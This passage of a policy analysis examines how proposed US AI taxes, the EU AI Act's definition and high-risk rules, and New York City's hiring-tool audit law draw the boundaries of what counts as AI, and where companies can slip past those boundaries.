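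The bill applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI business, which includes "activities related to" AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or the making of advanced robotics. Osmonbekov describes it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but its wording covers many more companies.

The tax liability jumps at the $200 million threshold. A company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes a half stake in itself. The existing owners gain from crossing the threshold only if the growth more than doubles the company's value. Otherwise, they would do better to turn customers away and stay below it.

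Splitting the company in two wouldn't reduce the receipts counted if the same people controlled both halves. An aggregation rule adds together the receipts of related companies, using the tax code's existing tests for when several firms count as one employer. The owners could still reduce the total by selling a product line or licensing the technology to unrelated companies.

The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also qualifies if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,000 American homes, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or has liquid cooling that reaches or submerges individual components.

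Under the numerical test, the tax office doesn't have to argue about what "at scale" means, but the test also covers sites that run no AI, such as a large Bitcoin mine that cools its machines by submerging them in liquid. An AI company could avoid meeting the test by using air cooling and racks that draw 19 kilowatts, or by building smaller sites that don't adjoin each other. It would then have to argue that it wasn't using AI at scale.

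Computing infrastructure means chips, and products containing them, that "will be used" in an AI data centre or for AI at scale. Ordinary hard drives could meet this definition, and air conditioners with electronic controls could too if it is read literally. Sellers often don't know where their products will end up, and some would have a reason not to ask and to sell through wholesalers.

"AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the same figure EU law uses. Each year the Treasury would adjust this threshold for improvements in training methods. If new methods gave the same result with half the operations, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10^24. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the tax by training more efficiently. But the adjustment also ties the definition to what 10^25 operations could achieve when the law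 passed. Once many ordinary companies can train a model of that quality, a tax on "systemically important AI activity" will cover them too.

The bill sets no such threshold for robots. It defines "advanced robotics" as any automated or semi-automated mechanical system for commercial use that uses AI to work "with partial or full independence from direct human control", but it doesn't define AI. A company that makes milking machines might owe half its shares because the machines use learned vision software to find the cow's udder. It could replace that software with hand-written rules and argue that the machines no longer use AI. Adding a camera to a factory arm could decide whether the arm counts, as it could under the European Parliament's list of robot features.

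The bill reduces this over-inclusion by requiring companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. The AI business couldn't share directors with, lend to or belong to a company outside the industry. The tax would then apply only to the separated AI company, so Google's owners wouldn't have to hand over half of its maps business.

However, separation requires someone to decide which parts of each company count as AI business, which can be difficult. Nvidia sells similar chips to gamers and to data centres, and Google's search engine now writes answers with a language model. Owners would also try to put valuable patents, staff and contracts into the company that the tax doesn't cover.

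The drafters took more care to prevent companies from avoiding the tax through changes on paper. Share buybacks don't reduce what a company owes, and the government receives a matching stake when the company issues more shares later. A foreign company that takes over a taxed business can still count as American, for example if the old owners hold most of its shares. Business customers must report large purchases of AI products and name the seller, which gives the tax office a second record of the seller's receipts. But the customers have to decide whether what they bought was "advanced robotics".

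### Electricity and company size

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a tax that needs no definition of AI. Her bill, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data centre just above that threshold would owe about $87,600 a year if it ran at full capacity, using about 8.76 million kilowatt-hours. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours.

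Data centres also store bank records and stream films, so this would cover far too much as a tax on AI. But Salinas calls it the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act and suggests spending the money on things such as affordable housing and infrastructure. If the concern is how data centres affect the places around them, a streaming company's electricity use is as relevant as an AI company's.

A small operator might divide its equipment between sites of less than a megawatt each. Large AI companies couldn't practically do that, but they could build abroad and serve American customers from there. A tax on tokens or revenue could still apply to those sales if the law based it on the customer's location.

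Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposes taxing the largest technology companies. In May, he had not decided whether AI companies' contributions to his proposed "AI Horizon Fund" would be a tax. The bill he introduced in September, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would use new taxes on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*).

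Advertising revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but it is a loose proxy for AI. Companies earned large sums from online advertising long before they had chatbots, and those sums don't measure how many jobs AI has replaced. Taxing this revenue fits better with the bill's aim, which the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly describes in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) as collecting from the companies that benefit most from AI. A smaller company could replace thousands of workers with AI and owe nothing under the bill.

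### Consumers or businesses

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that the most important boundary is between final consumption and business use. They would tax the tokens a person uses to plan a holiday, but not those an accounting firm uses to prepare its clients' tax returns.

Their reason is an economic result from Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) that a government should avoid taxing the things businesses use in production. Suppose the accounting firm can do a job with $100 worth of tokens or with some other method that costs $105. A 10 percent token tax raises the cost of using tokens to $110, so the firm chooses the other method. The job now uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on what the final customer pays would raise money without giving the firm a reason to choose the more expensive method.

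Korinek and Lockwood apply this to an economy that AI transforms in two stages. In the first stage, workers earn a shrinking share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so taxes on human consumption no longer raise enough revenue.

| Tax on | What it amounts to | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
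|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tax on capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Robots | Tax on capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Tokens | Tax on consumption, if businesses are exempt | First stage |
| Robot services, such as home cleaning | Tax on consumption | First stage |
| Digital services | Tax on consumption | First stage |

H.R. 10044 doesn't follow this advice, because it taxes AI companies' sales to both businesses and consumers. A tax on data-centre electricity doesn't follow it either, because that electricity is always a business input. Steyer's proposal did the opposite of what the advice recommends, since his campaign said it would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government.

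Most countries can already separate the two groups through value-added tax (VAT), which businesses can reclaim on what they buy but consumers can't. Some people would claim private use as business use, and a freelancer might use one chatbot subscription for both, but tax offices have long dealt with such claims for cars and phones. The United States has no VAT, so Congress would have to create a similar system or work through state sales taxes.

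Korinek and Lockwood also see advantages in public ownership of AI companies, because it can raise money without discouraging investment. A sudden levy on existing wealth could in theory do the same, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear another one. S. 4825 would give investors good reason for that fear, because it applies to every company that later passes $200 million. Anyone founding an AI company would know in advance that they would lose half of it if it passed that threshold.

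### The case for a token tax

Irwin and colleagues argue that token taxes are easier to enforce than other robot taxes and raise money in the right place, the country where the AI is used. If a customer in Greece uses a model that runs in another country, Greece can tax the tokens on that customer's bill. A higher Greek corporate tax wouldn't reach profits that the AI company records elsewhere.

To enforce a tax on AI tokens, Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the number of tokens an AI company reports. An AI company can misstate that number by splitting the same text into tokens in a different valid way, or by hiding tokens that the model produces while it reasons. If the cloud company can't verify the number from outside, it would apply an average for that type of model. If that also failed, the AI company would have to open its systems to auditors. Irwin and colleagues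 concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably, so for now the tax would need audits.

Much of this seems unnecessary for the tax Irwin and colleagues propose. It would be a percentage of the billed cost, which a tax office can check against invoices, as it does for other sales taxes. Token counts matter when tokens aren't billed separately, as with free chatbots, flat subscriptions or companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues have no ready way to tax companies in that last group, but they suggest research into registers of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how its owner uses it.

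A more serious problem is that exempting business use conflicts with the purpose of the tax. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which should remove the incentive to replace workers with machines, but they also accept Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use. If a bank replaces its call centre with a chatbot, the tokens are a business input, so the bank pays no token tax on them. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it removes the tax where most of the replacement happens.

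Taxing business use may still be justified. Korinek and Lockwood discuss work by Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), who find that a tax on labour-replacing technology can be worthwhile even though it makes production less efficient. The tax gives inventors a reason to develop tools that help workers instead, which is useful if compensating the losers afterwards is costly. The effect fades once machines have removed most of the value of human labour. Casar's decision to tax business use is easier to defend on this ground than as a way of raising revenue.

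### The case against any AI-specific tax

Many tax experts think governments should tax income or consumption the same way whatever technology produces it. Holtz-Eakin says governments can still tax income and consumption that are generated in a new way. Bloomberg Government reports that Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, says an AI excise tax would hurt competitiveness and consumers would end up paying it. He would prefer to extend VAT to digital services that it doesn't yet cover.

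Experts who want to raise more money from the AI boom often favour broad tax changes, which don't require a definition of a token, a robot or AI. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption without raising enough to reduce the national debt much. They would reform capital taxation generally. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy also favours broad changes, including rules that would tax investment in automation about as heavily as labour.

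But the current tax system isn't neutral either. Ramzanali describes sales-tax exemptions, property-tax reductions and fast write-offs that already subsidise data centres. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute wants to abolish such subsidies, though he also warns that blocking data centres would send them abroad. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would deny the fast write-off only to AI data centres, which would require a definition of an AI data centre. Ending the write-off for all equipment would avoid the need for that definition, but it would also raise taxes on companies that have nothing to do with AI.

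When asked why he didn't simply raise corporate taxes, Casar said that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. Ramzanali gives the stronger reason that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue and $11 billion in costs would owe no corporate income tax, but it would owe $300 million under H.R. 10044. Supporters of neutral taxes can reply that a company losing money has no gains to share yet. Its shareholders may already have large gains, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would tax some of those gains as the shares rise in value or when they pass to heirs.

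## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The American tax bills mostly count tokens, revenue or electricity instead of defining AI. The European Union's AI Act had to define AI because it sets rules for AI in general, from software that marks exams to software that assesses asylum claims. The definition changed a good deal between the first draft in April 2021 and the law that entered into force in August 2024.

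### The 2021 list of techniques

The European Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that met two conditions. It had to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and its developers had to have used at least one technique from a list in an annex. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from data
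- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

The first condition excluded very little, since most software produces output for a purpose someone chose. The definition therefore relied on the list to separate AI from other software, but the list's third group covered a lot of ordinary software. A spreadsheet that draws a trend line through last year's sales uses a statistical approach, and a navigation app that looks for the shortest route uses a search method. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, agreed on a version without the third group so that the definition would distinguish AI from simpler software.

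The broad definition was less harmful than it sounds, because even the 2021 proposal limited most duties to certain risky uses. The sales spreadsheet would have counted as an AI system, but with almost no duties. The objection was stronger for simple software put to a risky use, such as a spreadsheet that a university uses to rank applicants by their average marks.

A list of techniques also goes out of date as developers invent new methods. The proposal would have let the Commission add to the list, but a company using a new method could have stayed outside the law in the meantime. The list would still have covered chatbots, since "machine learning" is broad enough to include large language models. The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits them less well, because a language model can draft a contract or write a poem even though nobody set either task as its objective during training.

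### Article 3(1), element by element

The final Act's definition does not list techniques. Article 3(1) closely follows a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had removed "human-defined" from its own wording in November 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude hardly anything.

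| Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Almost nothing; even quantum and biological computers qualify |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Very little; a system can pick up its goals from training data |
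| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only follows rules people wrote, and perhaps some simple statistics |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little; changing a flow of data is enough |

The definition depends on the word "infers". Under Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, inference includes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. The European Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to how developers build a system, so a spam filter trained on labelled emails qualifies even if it stops learning once people start using it.

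The recital lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. These are two of the three groups from the 2021 list, but they now appear in an explanatory paragraph. Under the recital, the definition also shouldn't cover systems that rely on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

The OECD wrote its definition for non-binding principles, where a vague boundary does little harm. The Act uses nearly the same words to decide who has legal duties and can face fines.

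### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission approved the guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them that July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. They exclude four kinds of software:

- **Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.** One example is a learned shortcut that speeds up part of a weather simulation.
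- **Basic data processing.** This includes databases, standard spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules is an example.
- **Simple prediction.** A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The reasons for these exclusions are not very consistent. The guidelines exclude basic data processing because its method involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. They exclude simple prediction because of its performance, while conceding that it may technically be machine learning. They treat an optimisation system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that it is basic data processing. Age is a poor guide to whether a system is AI, because neural networks have read handwritten cheques since the 1990s.

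The chess example is also odd, because the guidelines list search methods among the logic-based techniques that count as AI but exclude a chess program that works by searching. On that reading, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might not count as AI.

The most consequential passage in the guidelines concerns regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The guidelines exclude systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression models are not AI systems, or only that tools for speeding up regression are not. The next sentence supports the first reading, because it says "those models" can infer but do no more than basic data processing. But the guidelines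 define basic data processing as involving no learning, and a regression model learns its weights from data. Regression also fits their description of supervised learning, since the model learns from labelled examples.

Many lenders use logistic regression to decide who gets a loan. One argument for treating regression like a neural network is that a person refused a loan is no better off when the decision came from a regression model. The argument for leaving regression out is that it lacks some of the dangers the Act addresses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency among those dangers. A small regression model is predictable, and anyone with its weights can check its arithmetic. But it can be just as biased as a neural network if it learned from biased lending decisions. Leaving regression out is therefore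 under-inclusive if the concern is discrimination, but much easier to defend if the concern is opacity.

Even simpler calculations can do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely because it spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Under the guidelines, such a program would probably count as basic data processing.

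### The high-risk list

The Act limits over-inclusion by also regulating systems according to their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing. Systems for these uses must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk under a separate provision. General-purpose models have their own rules, which rely partly on a compute threshold. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

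Point 5(a) of the list covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, though McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for fraud detection. Point 5(a) has no such exception. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a benefits office's program that flags suspicious claims as high-risk, even if a person then investigates each one.

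Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company can't avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. The European Commission is more lenient about small businesses. It says sole traders count as natural persons, but also that a credit score for a business owner whose firm isn't a separate legal entity falls outside point 5(b) if it uses only business data. For a self-employed plumber, the distinction between business and personal finances may depend mostly on which bank account the lender looks at.

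Annex III's list of high-risk uses applies only to AI systems, so it can't bring in software that the definition wrongly leaves out. As the European Commission points out, the Act therefore doesn't cover every automated decision system. The Act's bans also apply only to AI systems. It prohibits some kinds of social scoring, for example, but the ban wouldn't cover a social score that officials calculate from a handwritten points table.

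### How providers can exempt themselves

Even a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
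- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The idea is that such systems don't materially influence the decision. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it has to enter the system in an EU database and document its reasoning before selling the system.

The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". Software that refers a case handler to the relevant law can qualify, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular claimant can't. The Commission seems generous in allowing a program that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision to qualify if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis could easily lead to a refusal, and case handlers who read every report closely would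 have little need for summaries.

Under the draft, a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve each output, so adding a button for a clerk, as the self-checkout retailer did, wouldn't work. The provider also can't obtain it by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless, because regulators would assess the modules together. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

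A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will repay a loan is. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of judging people, so this rule excludes much of what Article 6(3) would otherwise exempt. A system can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. For example, a program that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses it if the program evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

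### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation mainly postponed the high-risk rules and left Article 3(1) and the four conditions in Article 6(3) unchanged.

| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system and the first bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
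| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies hadn't written the technical standards that companies would use to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

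The Commission had proposed that providers using Article 6(3) should no longer have to register their systems. The European Union kept registration but reduced the information providers must enter, so they no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but can see the provider's reasons only if a regulator obtains and publishes them.

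The omnibus also clarified that a company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell it for years without complying, while a competitor that launches a day later must comply from the start. The first company also has a reason not to improve its tool. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

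A list of techniques has returned in a new annex, but it only specifies which types of AI each testing body is qualified to assess. The types include expert systems, machine learning on images, and generative AI. The list also has a category for "emerging" technologies, including AI agents, so it also covers new techniques.

The draft guidelines on high-risk systems were due on 2 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The Commission didn't publish them until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

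### Two programs under each text

Suppose a city uses a program to decide who gets a housing benefit. Programmers have copied the rules from the city's regulations. An applicant qualifies if they live in the city, have less than €10,000 in savings, and earn less than €1,600 a month plus €400 for each child.

Suppose also that a bank scores loan applicants with a logistic regression fitted to 50,000 past loans. The model calculates z = −3 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (debt as a share of yearly income) and estimates the chance of default as 1 / (1 + e^−z). The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent. An applicant whose debts equal 40 percent of her yearly income has an estimated 18 percent chance of default if she has missed one payment and 35 percent if she has missed two, so the bank refuses her only in the second case.

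| Test | Benefits program | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Arguably covered, as a logic-based approach | Covered, as machine learning and as statistics |
| Article 3(1) and recital 12 | Probably not covered; people wrote all the rules | Covered on a plain reading; it learned from data |
| 2025 guidelines | Not covered, unless it works as an expert system | Disputed |
| Annex III | Listed use, if it is an AI system | Listed use, if it is an AI system |
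| Article 6(3) exemption | Not available; it decides eligibility | Not available; it profiles people |

Whether the benefits program counts as an AI system could depend on how the programmers built it, even if every version would refuse the same people. If they wrote the rules as ordinary code, it is basic data processing. If they stored the rules in a knowledge base and used a general reasoning program to apply them, it resembles the expert systems that the guidelines include. A city could therefore avoid the Act by choosing ordinary code, and a citizen wrongly refused benefits would have to rely on other law, such as the right to appeal or data-protection limits on automated decisions.

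The bank can avoid the high-risk rules only by arguing that a regression model isn't an AI system, because Annex III lists credit scoring and the profiling exception rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. It might try to strengthen that argument by turning the weights into a points table, with 9 points for each missed payment, and having a manager approve the table as company policy. The program would follow fixed rules that a person had signed. But people wouldn't have "solely" defined those rules, because the weights came from a regression, and the guidelines also consider how developers built a system. A regulator could make that case if it obtained the bank's development records, since the points table doesn't show where the numbers came from.

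## New York City's hiring-tool law and its narrow reading

The bank could avoid the EU's rules only by arguing that its software isn't AI. Under New York City's law on hiring software, an employer can make the easier argument that the software has little influence on its decisions.

The city had struggled to define automated decision systems before. In 2018 it set up a task force to recommend rules for the ones its agencies used. The City Council had defined such systems broadly, as computerised algorithms that make decisions or help people make them. Some officials worried that this covered every calculator and spreadsheet in city government, and the task force hadn't settled the question when it reported in November 2019.

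The Council then turned to private employers. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

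The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that it selects, then divides each share by the highest share. In the city's example, a tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, so the "impact ratio" for women is about 0.98. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under discrimination law.

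### The Council's definition

New York City's law defines an "automated employment decision tool" as a computational process, derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", that produces a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The process counts only if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in employment decisions that affect people.

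The last condition is narrower than it sounds, because the law defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. ForHumanity, a charity that writes criteria for AI audits, has listed 58 uses of software in managing workers, including setting pay, assigning shifts and tracking keystrokes, and the law does not cover most of the uses on that list.

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) also lists tools it doesn't cover, including junk email filters, firewalls, databases, calculators and spreadsheets. The list seems meant to solve the task force's problem, but the wording is unclear. The Code excludes a tool that doesn't support or replace decisions "and that does not materially impact natural persons", and gives the listed tools as examples. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants supports a decision and affects people. Either the list excludes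 it anyway because it is a spreadsheet, or the list excludes only spreadsheets that do neither, which the main definition wouldn't have covered.

### How the department narrowed it

The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department published a first draft of its rule in September 2022 and a second that December, and began enforcing the final version on 5 July 2023. Under the rule, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a decision in only three situations:

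- The employer relies on the output alone and considers nothing else.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides, illustrates each situation with an example about screening résumés. In the first, software alone chooses who gets an interview. In the second, software and human reviewers both score applicants, but the software's scores count for more. In the third, people pick ten applicants, and the software then removes those who aren't a "good fit".

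Under the rule, software that supplies 40 percent of an applicant's total score doesn't substantially assist the decision if another criterion supplies the other 60 percent, though an ordinary reader would probably say it does. Even supplying half the score isn't enough if a single other criterion supplies the other half, because the software doesn't count for more than that criterion.

The rule also narrowed the list of techniques. The EU had already had trouble with this kind of definition. Under the rule, the tool must produce a prediction or classification, and a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and how much each one matters. The December draft had also required developers to refine the model by cross-validation or with training and testing data, but the department dropped this condition to expand the final rule's scope.

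The law also defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific job. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a page of answers to common questions, the law therefore doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. Software that never shows a job to older women, for example, wouldn't need an audit. After people apply, the law covers screening at any stage, not just the final choice.

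### The arguments over narrowing

The department gave little explanation for the three situations. In its notice of the final rule, it said only that it had modified the definition "to ensure greater focus".

Businesses made a fuller case in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), a collection of letters about the December draft. ADP, a payroll company that also supplies hiring tools, said the test kept the law from interfering with "supplemental uses" of machine learning by limiting it to cases where a tool was the primary factor in a decision. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a narrower law that covered only employers relying on a tool's output alone. It also wanted an exemption for software that searches résumés for qualifications, because employers had many applications to review and faced a labour shortage.

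The volume of applications is a real problem. In a comment on the department's online comment page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, or about 29 for each. It said it needed data analytics to process them, although its main objection was to the ten-day notice period. Another commenter argued that recruiters who glance at a résumé for ten seconds are also biased and that nobody audits them. That argument supports auditing human screening too, but it also means a broad law could push employers back to human screening that is no fairer than the tools.

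The objectors mostly argued that the rule left out the way employers normally use these tools. BABL AI, an auditing firm, said employers very rarely relied on a single score, made it the primary factor or let it overrule a person. Recruiters usually see the score on a screen with other information about the applicant. Data & Society, a research institute, suspected that very few employers with such a tool would meet the definition. BABL AI earns money from audits and Credo AI, another objector, sells compliance software, so both had an interest in a broad law. The US Chamber and ADP had an interest in a narrow one, and ADP agreed with the objectors that the test excluded tools that were not the main factor.

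Weight is also hard to measure. Credo AI said very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision. Data & Society asked whether the rule would cover a score that counts for 20 percent if eight other factors count for 10 percent each. Read literally, the rule would cover that score, but not one that counts for 49 percent if a single other factor counts for 51. Coverage therefore depends partly on how an employer divides up its other criteria, which is unrelated to how much harm a biased score could do.

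The worker-side law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp expected employers to describe every use of software as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no single factor counts most. It conceded that employers who lied about this would risk a penalty, but thought violations would be hard to uncover and harder to prove. The firm also objected that the December draft covered only outputs that overrule another conclusion, while the September draft had covered those that "overrule or modify" one. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned that employers could call an output a recommendation and have someone approve it. Laws elsewhere that depend on the degree of human involvement have a similar loophole.

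The department could have answered that the word "substantially" must exclude some systems, and that employers need a test they can apply. Data & Society proposed auditing every system that scores applicants, however much weight the scores carry. That rule would have been easy to apply, but it would have required audits of scores that recruiters hardly look at. The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested a middle course, covering any output that is "an important or significant factor", but this is about as vague as the Council's own wording.

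Objections to the list of techniques had more effect, and the department removed the condition about cross-validation and training data. But it kept the requirement that a computer at least partly set the inputs and their importance. Credo AI gave the example of a program that counts how many words a résumé shares with a job advertisement and reports the total as a measure of fit. Under the final rule, this program probably still falls outside the law if a person chose the words and weighted them equally, though it could easily favour applicants who describe their experience in a particular way.

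### One résumé scorer, three employers

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a retailer in New York City each receive 200 applications for a job and want to interview 20 people. All three use the same software, which has learned from past hiring to score résumés from 0 to 100.

The bank interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The hospital has a recruiter rate each applicant out of 100, then calculates a total that is 60 percent the recruiter's rating and 40 percent the software's score. It interviews applicants whose total is at least 70. The retailer sorts applicants by score, and its recruiters read résumés from the top until they find 20 people they like, usually after about 60 résumés.

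| Employer | Use of the score | Council's words | Department's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The only factor | Covered | Covered |
| Hospital | 40 percent of the total | Probably covered | Not covered; the recruiter's rating counts for more |
| Retailer | Decides who gets read first | Probably covered | Disputed |

The software score can still determine which of the hospital's applicants get an interview. Someone with a recruiter's rating of 80 and a software score of 30 has a total of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, and doesn't get one. With a software score of 55, the total would have been 70, which is enough. The software didn't overrule the recruiter, because the recruiter gave only a rating, not a decision. But it did modify the result, so the September draft might have covered the hospital.

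Whether the hospital needs an audit also depends on how its form divides the recruiter's ratings. If the recruiter rated experience and qualifications separately, each worth 30 percent, the software's 40 percent would be the largest weight and the hospital would need an audit, even if every applicant's total stayed the same. A hospital that started with separate ratings could combine them and fall outside the law without changing how it hires.

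The retailer's recruiters leave about 140 of the 200 résumés unread. An inspector could argue that the retailer rejected those applicants on their scores alone, which would make the tool the only factor at that stage. The retailer would reply that the software only ranks applications and that recruiters are free to keep reading. TruEra, a company that tests AI models, said in its comments that it was unclear whether the rule would apply in a similar case, where software produces a shortlist and a manager makes the final choice.

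Someone who applied to all three employers might therefore learn about the software only from the bank, even though bias in the software could keep them from getting an interview at any of the three.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

The employer decides whether its use of a tool falls within the law. It doesn't have to register that judgement or explain it to anyone, unlike a provider that claims an exemption under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in a note on the final rule (2023) that employers apparently need no audit if their use falls outside the three situations.

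Few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report from the September after enforcement began, found only five companies' results. *Null Compliance* (2024) was a more systematic study by researchers at Cornell University and Data & Society. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information about 391 employers as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

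| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that seemed to meet the law's requirements. The sample consisted mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers whose audits the researchers had already found, so the 5 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary employers. On the other hand, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent to people after they applied. They may also have missed pages that were hard to find.

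A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible explanations:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It accepts that it is covered but is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and chose not to publish it.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
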